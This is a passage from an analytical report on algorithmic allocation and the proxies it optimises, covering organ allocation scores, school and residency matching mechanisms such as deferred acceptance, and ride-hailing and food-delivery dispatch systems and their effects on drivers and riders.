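Committees had been working on similar scores for other organs, and the kidney and pancreas committees published their first concept paper in 2021. But HRSA told the OPTN to pause this work until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation, as HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains. Lungs were still the only organ under continuous distribution in late 2026.

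Hearts still go to patients according to six levels of urgency. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that Lyden and colleagues tested a replacement score based on five laboratory measurements and four devices that support a failing heart. The new score had an average AUC of 0.807, compared with 0.693 for the six levels. When the researchers used it to rerank the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts, those ranked first had a six-week death rate without a transplant of 15.7%, compared with 11.2% in the original ranking, so the new score was better at finding patients in immediate danger.

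One of the researchers, William Parker, said such a policy could save more lives. That seems plausible, but the researchers reranked past candidates and didn't track what happened to anyone under the new system. A better measure of urgency also doesn't settle how much weight urgency should get relative to survival after the transplant.

### Livers in the United Kingdom

Britain's liver scheme had a more basic problem with what it measured. Until March 2018, livers went to hospitals by geographic zone, and doctors then favoured the patients in greatest need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for transplants, then began offering many livers nationally to named patients. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the aims are to increase the years of life gained from transplants and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

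The scheme ranks most patients by their *Transplant Benefit Score*, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as the patient's estimated survival over five years with the liver on offer, minus the estimate without a transplant. The score therefore expresses benefit, the third of Das's principles, as a formula, but it excludes survival after the fifth year.

A hypothetical pair of patients shows the effect:

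| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years within the next 5, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Expected years within the next 5, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| **Five-year benefit** | **1.0** | **2.0** |
| Expected years within the next 20, without a transplant | 5 | 3 |
| Expected years within the next 20, with a transplant | 17 | 9 |
| **Twenty-year benefit** | **12** | **6** |

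Under the five-year score, the older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain twice as many years over the longer period. The fault here is in the choice of measure, which is a poor proxy for the scheme's own aim of gaining years of life. Perfect forecasts would not help, because every number in the table could already be correct, and reweighting the two five-year estimates would still leave out the years gained after the fifth.

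Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients because the algorithm predicts that older people gain more from a transplant. Some of the same critics had already replied in the *Lancet* to letters about their concerns with the score (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*).

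Some evidence also supports the scheme. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and that death rates became more equal across age groups. Allen, Taylor and colleagues tested the principle in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They built one model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulated allocation by need, by outcome and by benefit, using patients whose data they had not used to build either model. This compares the score with realistic alternatives, but only over five years, so it can't show what a longer horizon would have gained.

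There is a reasonable case for a five-year horizon. Longer forecasts depend on patients who had their transplants long ago, when treatment was different, so extending the horizon would reduce one error and increase another. It would also move livers away from older people. Someone who thinks a 62-year-old and a 30-year-old should have the same chance of surviving the wait could consider the new pattern a success. The two sides therefore disagree partly about the goal, and better forecasts will not resolve that.

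The health service has revised parts of the scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant commissioned new analyses and simulations of the score, and names Ian Rowe, a co-author of the critics' papers, among those involved. The document still defines benefit over five years. A separate change gives priority to patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure, in which someone with long-standing liver disease suddenly suffers organ failure. The Royal Free Hospital says that many of these patients are in their thirties or forties and that doctors previously considered them too sick for a transplant. About 70% died within 28 days. The British Liver Trust, a charity, reports that hospitals listed 52 such patients during a pilot.

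This priority rule, added alongside the score, helps one group of younger patients whose need is obvious within weeks. It doesn't help a young person with a slower disease, whose main gain from a transplant comes after the fifth year.

The scheme also had an ordinary software fault. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, according to its *Ninety Month Review*. The change affected how many patients appeared on the list for each liver. Anyone who compares results from before and after 2019 has to separate its effects from those of the score.

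### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Many people with kidney failure have a relative who wants to donate but whose kidney isn't compatible. In a *kidney exchange*, two or more such pairs swap donors. A program usually searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but several sets often tie. For example, if pair A can swap with either pair B or pair C, but not both, two people get kidneys either way, so maximising transplants doesn't determine which swap to choose.

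Freedman and colleagues (2020) proposed to break these ties with weights estimated from people's judgements. They first asked members of the public which characteristics should matter. They then described patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had a history of cancer. These characteristics make eight types of patient, and participants said who should get the kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs.

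The researchers gave each type a weight, *p*, chosen so that the probability of people preferring type *i* to type *j* was as close as possible to

*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

If 80% of people prefer one type of patient to another, for instance, the preferred type's weight should be about four times as large. The program first finds the maximum number of transplants, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total weight among those that achieve that number. In simulated exchanges, patients of the favoured types got kidneys more often and those of the least favoured types less often, and the total number of transplants did not fall.

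This design limits the damage that bad weights can do, because they can never reduce the number of transplants. It combines a weighted sum with a strict priority order, and the order is debatable too. It may repeatedly pass over patients who are hard to match in favour of larger sets of easy swaps, and weights that only break ties can't prevent this. Das mentions a rule by McElfresh and Dickerson that gives up some efficiency in a kidney exchange to protect a chosen group.

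The experiment shows that a program can learn weights from ordinary people, though combining their answers raises problems familiar from voting theory. The weights may still be unfair. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients would receive scarce dialysis treatment, and Das cites a later judgement that it relied heavily on social worth, especially economic status. Survey participants can have similar prejudices. Someone may rank heavy drinkers low because they expect the new kidney to fail sooner or because they think drinkers deserve it less, and the estimated weight would be the same. Doctors could replace the weight with a tested forecast if the reason is medical, but if it is about what people deserve, somebody has to decide whether that belongs in the objective.

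## Matching by ranked preferences

Every score in organ allocation depends on weights that somebody has to choose. School districts and hospital training programmes often use a method with no weights and no total to maximise. For school places, families rank schools, schools rank children, and a fixed procedure turns the rankings into places. The method's designers promise that the result will have certain properties whatever rankings people submit, but not that it will be the best on any scale.

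The best-known property is *stability*, which means that no student and school would both prefer each other to the matches they were given. If such a pair existed, the student could phone the school, and the school could admit them in place of a student it liked less, undoing part of the official result.

### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013), proved that a stable matching always exists and gave a procedure for finding one, called *deferred acceptance*:

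1. Each student applies to her first choice.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next school on her list.
4. Each school compares its new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the ones it ranks highest and rejects the others.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no rejected student has a school left to try. The places then become final.

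Suppose there are three students and three schools with one seat each.

| Student | Ranks schools | School | Ranks students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C | B | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C | 2, 1, 3 |

Student 1 applies to B, and students 2 and 3 apply to A. A holds student 3 and rejects student 2. Student 2 then applies to B, which prefers her to student 1, so B rejects student 1. Student 1 applies to A and displaces student 3. Student 3 applies to B, but B rejects her, and she ends up at C. The result is 1-A, 2-B, 3-C.

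The result is stable because any student who prefers another school to her own must have already applied there and been rejected for someone the school ranked higher. Schools only replace a student with one they rank higher, so the school still has no reason to want her at the end. Gale and Shapley also proved that every student does at least as well in this matching as in any other stable one.

But students 1 and 2 each have the other's first choice. If they swapped, both would be better off and student 3 would still be at C. The new matching would be unstable, because student 3 prefers A to C and A ranks her above student 2. Stability therefore conflicts with *efficiency* for students. A matching is efficient for students if no student could do better without another doing worse.

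Whether student 3's claim on A deserves this protection depends on how A ranks students. If A ranks by exam marks, she has earned her priority over student 2, but if A ranks by lottery, blocking the swap denies two students their first choices without benefiting her.

### Who can gain by lying

A procedure is *strategy-proof* for a group if none of its members can gain by submitting a false ranking, whatever everyone else submits. When students do the applying, deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for them but not for the schools. The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure can always produce a stable matching and be strategy-proof for both sides.

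A case from Gale and Shapley's paper shows why any stable procedure can reward lying. Ida prefers North school and Jo prefers South, but North prefers Jo and South prefers Ida. There are two stable matchings, one that gives both students their first choice and one that gives both schools theirs. If the procedure selects the students' favourite, North can claim that it would rather leave its seat empty than admit Ida. The only stable matching is then the one that sends Jo to North, so any stable procedure must give North the student it prefers. If the procedure selects the schools' favourite, Ida can get into North by claiming that she would never attend South.

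If a district ran deferred acceptance and then let students make swaps like the one between students 1 and 2, students would have a reason to lie about their preferences. Suppose student 2 really ranks the schools A, C, B. If she reports this, she gets C, and the other two get their first choices. If she lists B second instead, deferred acceptance gives her B, which she can swap with student 1 for A. Student 3, who would have had A, ends up at C. *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) proves more generally that no strategy-proof procedure can improve on deferred acceptance for some students without ever making another student worse off.

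The main alternative, *top trading cycles*, gives up stability. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student it ranks highest. Whenever this forms a loop, every student in the loop gets the school she points to. In the original example, student 1 points to B, B to student 2, student 2 to A, and A to student 1, so students 1 and 2 get their first choices immediately. The procedure is strategy-proof and efficient for students, but it disregards student 3's claim on A. A version of it also underlies proposals for kidney exchange.

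### Boston's old procedure

Until 2005, Boston considered everyone's first choices and made those places final before looking at second choices. Under this simpler rule, with the rankings in the table, student 1 gets B and student 3 gets A. Student 2 finds B full and has to take C, although B ranks her first. She would have got B by pretending that it was her first choice.

This rule maximises the number of students who get their stated first choice. In the 2001–02 school year, between 77% and 86% of students in the main entry grades did. That figure was an unreliable proxy for how many families were satisfied, because families had good reason to misstate their preferences. The district's own guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of admission, and a parents' group taught its members to pick a safe second choice.

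Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found the distortion in the records. Lyndon elementary school had 50 places. 151 students ranked it first, but only 45 ranked it second, because the school was always full by the time the old rule considered second choices.

Other families did not know this. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 used their top two choices on schools that each had more first-choice applicants than seats. Their second choice was wasted, and 782 of these students got no school on their list. The researchers estimated that 63 of the 782 would have got one if they had deleted the wasted choice.

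The records prove that some families made harmful mistakes, but nobody knows the families' true preferences, so the records can't confirm the common description of honest families losing out to cunning ones. The 63 cases are a minimum because the researchers counted only one kind of mistake, which they could recognise without knowing what a family wanted.

Boston's school committee voted in July 2005 to adopt deferred acceptance. When researchers reran the old elementary school preference lists under the new method, the share of students getting their stated first choice fell from 77.9% to 73.7%, so a district still using that measure would have judged the reform a failure.

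Rankings show the order of a family's preferences but not their strength, which gives the old rule a reasonable defence. Suppose two families both prefer A to B, but only one of them cares much. Deferred acceptance uses A's priorities or a lottery to choose between them. Under the old rule, the family that cares less might rank B first to be safe, leaving A to the other.

However, a family's willingness to gamble also depends on what happens if it loses. In a model by Akbarpour, Kapor and Neilson (2022), students prefer a procedure that they can manipulate to a strategy-proof one if and only if they have an outside option, such as a private school. The old rule may therefore have rewarded families with an outside option as much as those with the strongest preferences.

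### New York's match

In 2003–04, New York began using deferred acceptance to assign more than 90,000 students a year to high schools. Under the old system, it was not unusual for as many as 45% of students who applied outside their neighbourhood to get none of their choices. Some schools also hid seats. An official said that a school with room for 100 children might declare 40 places and fill the other 60 privately. Stability mattered in New York because schools had shown that they would bypass official results they disliked.

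Many schools ranked large groups of students equally, so the city needed a lottery. Officials thought it fairer to draw a new number for each student at every school. In simulations on the 2006–07 lists, an average of 32,105 students got their first choice when each student had one number for all schools, compared with 29,850 with separate numbers. But the single number also left about 190 more students unassigned. The city chose the single number after seeing similar results from the first year's lists.

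Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, who had helped to design the system, also calculated how many students its guarantees kept from schools they preferred. If the city had given up strategy-proofness, about 1,500 students (1.9%) could have moved to a school they preferred, with nobody worse off and the matching still stable. Giving up stability as well would have helped about 4,300 more (5.5%). In Boston, the corresponding numbers were negligible. The calculations assume that families would have submitted the same lists even if lying could get them a better school, so the city could not have counted on these gains.

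The extra swaps would also have left about 34,900 students with a broken claim like student 3's, roughly eight for every student who gained. None of them would have been at a worse school than in the stable matching. But more than 90% of the broken claims involved programmes that ranked students themselves, and these would have had a reason to bypass the match and admit students they preferred. I find this a stronger argument for stability than the students' complaints, though it doesn't apply in a city where schools have no say in whom they admit.

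According to the study's *Online Appendix*, the share of applicants assigned to their first choice rose from 40.2% in the new system's first year to 46.5% in 2006–07. Families had little reason to misstate their first choice by then, so the figure is more trustworthy than Boston's. However, changes in the schools or the applicants could also explain the rise.

### The residency match

American hospitals have hired newly qualified doctors through a central match since the early 1950s. Before that, they competed by making offers earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s they typically signed students two years before the job began. In the mid-1990s, students began to suspect that the match favoured hospitals and that students could gain by misreporting their preferences. In theory both suspicions were correct, because the procedure worked much like deferred acceptance with hospitals making the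 offers.

*The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes the replacement procedure they designed, in which applicants apply to hospitals rather than the reverse. The match's board adopted it in May 1997 and first used it in March 1998 to fill about 20,000 jobs. The conflict of interest the students had identified was real, but it affected almost nobody. Roth and Peranson had run both procedures on the lists from five earlier years and found that only about one applicant in a thousand would have got a different job. Opportunities to gain by misreporting preferences were similarly rare. Each applicant can interview at only a few hospitals, which leaves very few possible stable matchings.

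Couples were a harder problem because they want two jobs near each other, which can make a stable matching impossible. Suppose Dana and Eli will work only if Dana gets the job at hospital A and Eli gets the job at hospital B. Fay, who is single, prefers A to B. Hospital A prefers Dana to Fay, but B prefers Fay to Eli.

If the couple takes both jobs, B prefers Fay, who has no job, to Eli. Once B replaces Eli with Fay, Dana leaves too, and Fay moves to the empty job at A. But A prefers Dana to Fay and the job at B is now empty, so the couple can return and the cycle starts again. No matching of these three people is stable. Roth and Peranson therefore had to rely on experiments with real lists, which showed that the simple theory was still a good approximation. This evidence that the procedure usually works is weaker than Gale and Shapley's proof.

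### What the guarantee leaves out

Deferred acceptance enforces whatever priorities it is given. In Boston, the district gave priority to children already attending a school or its feeder school, then to those with a sibling there, and, for half of each school's seats, to those living within walking distance. A lottery broke the remaining ties. Stability protects claims based on any of these rules equally, whether or not the rule is fair.

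A detail that looks technical, such as the order in which a school fills its seats, can undo a policy. Suppose 100 children who live nearby and 100 who don't all want the same school, which has 100 seats and reserves half of them for nearby children. With no reserved seats, a lottery would admit about 50 from each group. If the school fills the reserved half first, the 50 nearby children with the best lottery numbers take those seats. The other nearby children all have poor numbers, so nearly all the open seats go to children from farther away, and the school still admits about 50 from each group. If the school fills the open half first, about 75 nearby children get in.

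Boston filled the reserved half first. Dur, Kominers and colleagues reported in 2018 that this order had unintentionally undermined the policy. The city abolished the walking-distance priority after the problem became public.

Strategy-proofness also doesn't give families better information. A parent can truthfully rank a school first when she knows it only by reputation, or stop looking for other schools because she wrongly expects to get her first choice. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues tested a remedy in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, where the application website warned families whose lists gave them a high risk of getting no place. They reported in 2022 that most of these families left their lists unchanged, but 22% added schools, which cut their risk by 58%.

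Some people misreport their preferences even when they cannot gain by it. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied applicants to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology, which used deferred acceptance. Applicants often ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, although the scholarship had no conditions. Weaker applicants were more likely to misreport. A strategy-proof rule removes any gain from misreporting, but people who misunderstand or distrust the rule can still hurt their own chances by doing it.

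New York also limited each applicant's list to 12 schools. Between 20% and 28% of applicants listed all 12, and anyone who wanted to list more had to choose which to leave off. Families who know their chances of admission can make this choice better.

### Matching rules that a program learns

Roth's theorem shows that no matching procedure can be both perfectly stable and perfectly strategy-proof, but a procedure could come close to both. In *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021) searched for such compromises by training a neural network. The network takes everyone's rankings as input and outputs the probability of each possible match.

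Its training penalises instability and opportunities to gain by lying. For each worker and firm, the first penalty multiplies the worker's expected gain from switching to the firm by the firm's expected gain from taking her. The product is zero unless both would gain, as in the definition of stability. The second penalty measures how much any participant could improve her chance of getting one of her top choices by lying, and the researchers search for harmful lies to add to the training data. A weight sets the relative importance of the two penalties, and changing it produces a range of procedures.

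The learned procedures achieved a much better balance than choosing at random between deferred acceptance and *random serial dictatorship*, in which participants take turns in random order to pick their favourite remaining partner. This comparison somewhat favours the network because, as the researchers acknowledge, random serial dictatorship can match people in two-sided markets to partners they find unacceptable. They use it because they know of no better strategy-proof benchmark.

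Small average penalties are also a weaker guarantee than a proof. A family that finds one of the rare profitable lies can use it and tell others, and then the submitted rankings no longer resemble those in the training data. Using the network means weighting the properties of the procedure instead of the students, so someone still has to decide how much instability to accept for a given reduction in lying.

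Newer designs guarantee strategy-proofness by construction and use training to pursue other goals, such as stability. In *MenuNet* (2026), a network gives each student a personal menu of chances at different schools, based on the schools' rankings, the number of seats and the other students' reports. The student's own ranking affects only what she gets from that menu, so she cannot improve the menu by lying. The network is trained to produce stable matches but does not guarantee them, and the proof of strategy-proofness covers only students.

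Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples*, address cases where the people in charge cannot state their goals as a formula. Their program learns from examples of matchings, using a form of serial dictatorship that is strategy-proof whatever the program learns. It predicted the matchings better than the alternatives they tested. The method directly addresses an incomplete objective, but if past officials unfairly favoured some applicants, a program that imitates those officials well will favour them too.

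*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines what happens when language models submit the rankings. A proof of strategy-proofness depends only on the procedure, so it applies to a language model as much as to a parent. But as the Israeli applicants' behaviour suggests, the proof does not guarantee that a model will report its user's preferences truthfully.

### Do good rules replace a complete objective?

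Market designers judge a marketplace mainly by how well people can use it, so nobody has to calculate how much a place at a given school is worth to each child. Roth's survey *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* says that good marketplaces bring many participants together, give them time to consider their options and make it safe to act on their preferences.

This approach has an advantage over the scores in the previous section because it needs no forecast of outcomes. Families judge for themselves how each child will do, whereas a liver score has to predict how long each patient will live. Strategy-proofness also remains effective against stronger optimisers, which is true of few of the proxies in this report. If every family had an expert program to help fill in its form, Boston's old rule would have become a contest between programs, while under deferred acceptance even the best program could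 only advise listing the schools in the family's true order.

The district still has an objective, but it now expresses most of it through the priorities, the number of seats, the lottery and the choice of which guarantee to give up. When Boston compared top trading cycles with deferred acceptance, the superintendent argued that a child's priority at a sibling's school should perhaps not be tradable. That was a judgement about the purpose of the priority, which no theorem could have settled. Judging afterwards whether a matching was good for students also requires a measure of welfare, which *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) sets out to provide.

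In *The normative gap*, Hitzig (2019) uses the Boston case to argue that policymakers' goals can differ from the objectives built into an economic design, and that the design can then make the policy harder to criticise. She calls this a "technology of depoliticization". Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a transparent procedure clarifies which questions remain for politics.

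Boston's experience supports both. Its committee publicly debated whether families should be able to trade priorities, and it rejected the procedure that a task force of residents had first recommended. But for years hardly anyone noticed that the order of filling seats was cancelling the walking-distance policy, so clear rules help political debate only if someone also checks who gets the places.

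The method also works only when people can rank their options in advance and wait for everyone else to do the same. Families choosing a school have months to do this, but a passenger who needs a car within minutes has no time to rank drivers. The platform therefore has to estimate what passengers and drivers want and choose an objective for them.

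## Ride-hailing and delivery platforms

A ride-hailing company keeps part of every fare, so unlike a school district assigning school places, it has a financial stake in the matches and also decides how to score them. Riders want short waits and low fares, drivers want steady, well-paid work, and the company wants a large gap between what riders pay and what drivers receive. Everyone can gain when a better match saves time, but the best match for one group often isn't the best for the others.

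### Matching in batches

The simplest rule is to send each rider the nearest free driver, in the order that requests arrive. Suppose driver 1 is 2 minutes from rider 1 and 3 minutes from rider 2, while driver 2 is 4 minutes from rider 1 and 9 minutes from rider 2. Rider 1 asks first and gets driver 1, which leaves driver 2 for rider 2. The pickups take 2 + 9 = 11 minutes in total.

In *batched matching*, the program collects requests for a few seconds and then compares whole sets of matches. Here it would send driver 2 to rider 1 and driver 1 to rider 2, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7 minutes. Rider 1 waits 4 minutes instead of 2 so that rider 2 can wait 3 instead of 9.

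*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the American company Lyft matches riders with drivers. Lyft's program gives each possible pair of rider and driver a weight, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total weight in which each person appears at most once. Most of Lyft's improvements over the years came from changing the weights or the pairs that the program considers.

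The weights matter because money can change which match is best. In the same example, suppose each minute of waiting adds five percentage points to the chance that a rider cancels. Rider 1 pays $18, of which the driver gets $8. Rider 2 pays $22, of which the driver gets $20. Driver 1 has earned $100 today, and driver 2 has earned $60 in the same number of hours.

| Measure | Nearest first | Batch |
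|---|---|---|
| Total pickup time | 11 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Expected pay for the two drivers together | $18.20 | $23.40 |
| Expected margin for the company | $10.10 | $9.70 |
| Expected gap between the drivers' earnings for the day | $36.20 | $50.60 |

The batch assignment has a shorter total pickup time and higher total driver pay. The company prefers nearest-first because the company keeps $10 of rider 1's fare but only $2 of rider 2's, so it would rather risk losing rider 2. Nearest-first also gives the better-paid trip to the driver who has earned less.

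If the company kept a fixed 25% of every fare, its expected margin would be $8.28 with the batch and $7.08 with nearest-first, so it would prefer the batch, which also gives drivers higher expected total pay. A fixed commission therefore gives the company a reason to raise total driver pay, which a variable commission can remove.

### How Lyft's program learned

A batch includes only the riders and drivers available at that moment, but each trip also moves a driver to a new place, where the next job may be hard to find. In 2021 Lyft therefore introduced a reinforcement-learning program that estimates how much a free driver can expect to earn over the next few hours from a given place and time. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 a.m. One earns $300 before stopping and the other earns $150, so the estimated value of that starting point is the average,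 $225.

Leaving out cancellations and a discount on later earnings, the weight of a match is

reward for the trip + value at the destination − value at the driver's current position.

Suppose the driver's current position is worth $225. A $45 trip to a suburb where a driver can expect another $190 has a weight of $10. A $20 trip to an airport that is short of drivers, where a position is worth $240, has a weight of $35, so the program favours the $20 trip. It corrects its estimates as new requests and matches come in.

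Lyft tested this with a *switchback* experiment, in which a whole region alternates between the old program and the new one. Assigning half of the riders to the new program would have missed part of the effect, because riders in the other half would also benefit if the program moved drivers to better places. The engineers chose the program for one period at random, used the other in the next period, and reversed the pattern the following week. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the engineers needed periods of more than four hours, and they discarded the data around each switch.

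The share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, five-star ratings rose by 1%, and Lyft estimated that it would gain more than $30 million a year in revenue. Azagirre and colleagues conclude that the program improved the entire Pareto frontier, to the benefit of riders, drivers and the company. The published results don't establish this, because they include no figure for drivers' pay. Drivers served more riders in total, but that doesn't show how much each driver earned per hour.

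### DiDi's mixed results

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test at the Chinese company DiDi. The program's reward is the fare, averaged with recent fares from the same area to keep temporary promotions from distorting it. The program scores each match by taking a weighted sum of the fare and the change in the driver's prospects, subtracting a penalty for things like a long pickup, and multiplying the result by the chance that the trip goes ahead.

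The engineers used a simulator to search for the trade-off weights that maximised a target such as total driver income. The resulting penalty for long pickups was more than a hundred times larger in one city than in another, apparently because riders in the first city cancelled more often. With a target like this, a rider's wait matters mainly because the rider may cancel and the fare will be lost, so a 15-minute wait that does not lead to a cancellation lowers the score very little.

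For two weeks, five cities alternated every three hours between this program and one DiDi already used. The average gain in total driver income, weighted by each city's number of requests, was 1.34%. The two largest markets gained 1.26% and 1.98%, but one small city lost 0.74%, and another gained 0.15% while completing a smaller share of requests. If each city counted equally, the average gain would be about 0.6%. The three-hour periods also look short compared with the time Lyft's markets needed to settle after a change. If DiDi's cities took as long, each period partly reflected the previous program, which probably made the difference between the programs look smaller than it was.

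*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the gain was only about one per cent because DiDi's existing matcher was already strong. DiDi's engineers also report a 5.3% improvement after the program took over a whole market, but they don't name the measure that improved. Lyft and DiDi both tested their own systems on their own data and chose which measures to publish. Their experiments were carefully designed, so the results deserve some trust, but only for the outcomes the companies reported.

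Research on ride-hailing dispatch does not always distinguish drivers' earnings from passengers' fares. Azagirre and colleagues describe Lyft's reward as the driver's earnings in one passage and the trip fare in another. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues say that total driver income is proportional to the value of completed trips. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) trains a program to shorten pickups in quiet periods and to maximise "total driver income" in busy ones, but defines that income as the total price of the trips. This matters because fares are a good proxy for drivers' pay only if drivers receive a stable share of them.

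### Uber separates fares from pay

In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber also stopped showing drivers what their passengers had paid and barred them from asking.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got round this with data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Working with Worker Info Exchange, a group that represents gig workers, they collected records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. They compared the years before and after the change.

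After adjusting for inflation, drivers' average pay per hour logged in and available fell from £22.20 to £19.06. Pay per hour spent carrying passengers or driving to collect them fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from waiting. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so extra drivers can shorten riders' waits at almost no cost to the company. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

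Uber told reporters that its cut had stayed stable. In the records, its average percentage per trip was still 25%, although the median rose to 29%. But Uber now took a higher percentage of expensive trips. For example, if it takes 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, its average percentage is 25%, but it keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31%. After paying the driver, but before its other costs, Uber kept £11.70 per hour of driving in 2023–24, up from £8.47 in 2020–22.

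The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and pointed out that drivers see what a trip pays before accepting it. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that drivers with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. They also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as an influx of new drivers. There is fairly strong evidence that pay fell for these drivers, but only weak evidence that the algorithm caused all of the decline.

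American estimates of the companies' cut vary widely, partly because people define it differently. In spring 2026, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) compared riders' and drivers' receipts in 12 in-person tests. It found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and nearly 50% of the fare, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Consumer Reports investigates how Uber, Lyft use AI to set what you pay* (2026). Uber's reply, *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), puts the company's average cut at about 20% after insurance, which it says accounts for 15% of the average fare in Texas and 31% in California. Adding insurance to Uber's cut gives very roughly 35% to 51%, so insurance could explain most of the disagreement.

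Uber also objected that the volunteers stood a few feet from their drivers, which nearly eliminated the part of a driver's pay that depends on the distance to the rider. This criticism is reasonable, and 12 tests are too few to estimate a national average. Some figures favour the companies, such as the record average gross pay of $15.78 a trip reported in *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* by Gridwise, a firm that sells data on gig work. However, pay per trip doesn't count waiting time, which accounted for most of the loss in the British records.

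### Fairness among drivers and their responses

A program that maximises total driver income can still distribute it unequally. *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (2019) shows in simulations how luck accumulates when each rider is matched with the nearest driver. A driver who drops someone on the outskirts has few riders nearby and stays there, while drivers in the centre keep getting work. The researchers tried a rule that also favours drivers who have earned least so far. It reduced inequality, and where most trips led outwards it raised average income because it put stranded drivers back to work.

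Greater equality usually reduces efficiency or profit. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) found that serving the worst-served neighbourhood was compatible with profit, but narrowing the spread of drivers' incomes was not. It therefore proposes leaving the matches unchanged and pooling part of each driver's daily income for redistribution. This preserves efficiency in theory, but it weakens the reward for working hard, which could change how drivers behave. *Uber Stable* (2024) describes another approach, by Sühr and colleagues, which evens out earnings over time in proportion to the hours each driver is active. Because drivers pay rent monthly, this seems more sensible than equalising every match.

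Drivers also adapt to the formulas platforms use. Platforms temporarily raise prices when riders outnumber free drivers, a practice called *surge pricing*. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington told the television station WJLA that they switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The program registered a shortage and raised the price, and the drivers then logged back in. The number of logged-in drivers was a usable proxy for supply until drivers learned to manipulate it.

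Surge pricing can also reward drivers for turning work down. If the surge doubles a driver's pay, it adds $8 to an $8 trip and $40 to a $40 trip, so a driver may reject the short trip and hope for a long one. Garg and Nazerzadeh, in *Driver Surge Pricing*, proved that multiplying pay can create this incentive and that adding a flat amount to each trip nearly removes it. Their work informed a change to Uber's surge payments.

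Other drivers accept work they don't want. Drivers at a workshop run by Binns and colleagues suspected that the system would send them fewer jobs if they rejected some. DiDi's engineers use the share of requests that drivers accept as one of their three main measures of success, but drivers who worry about losing work might accept more jobs without liking them any better.

### Delivery times in China

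A food delivery platform's records can become misleading as people adapt to its targets. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*. A former manager of a delivery station for Meituan, one of the largest platforms, told the magazine that the time limit for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders kept up by speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic. The magazine cited police figures showing that a delivery rider was injured or killed in Shanghai every two and a half days in the first half of 2017.

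The riders' faster times then became data for setting new limits. Suppose that a program sets each month's limit at the previous month's average delivery time, and riders aim to arrive 5% early to avoid fines. A limit of 60 minutes falls to 57 in the first month and to about 38 by the ninth. The program's forecasts would look good throughout, because riders would keep meeting the limits, and customers would get their food sooner. The harm would fall on riders and other road users, whose safety is not in the formula. As in the multitask result, a strong reward for speed draws effort away from care, which the program does not measure.

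Within days of the article, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility, and its rival Ele.me let customers choose to wait longer. In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms not to base riders' targets on the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery times. Seow and Zhang (2021) reported in November that riders still faced penalties for lateness, and one rider said that his time limit included the restaurant's cooking time.

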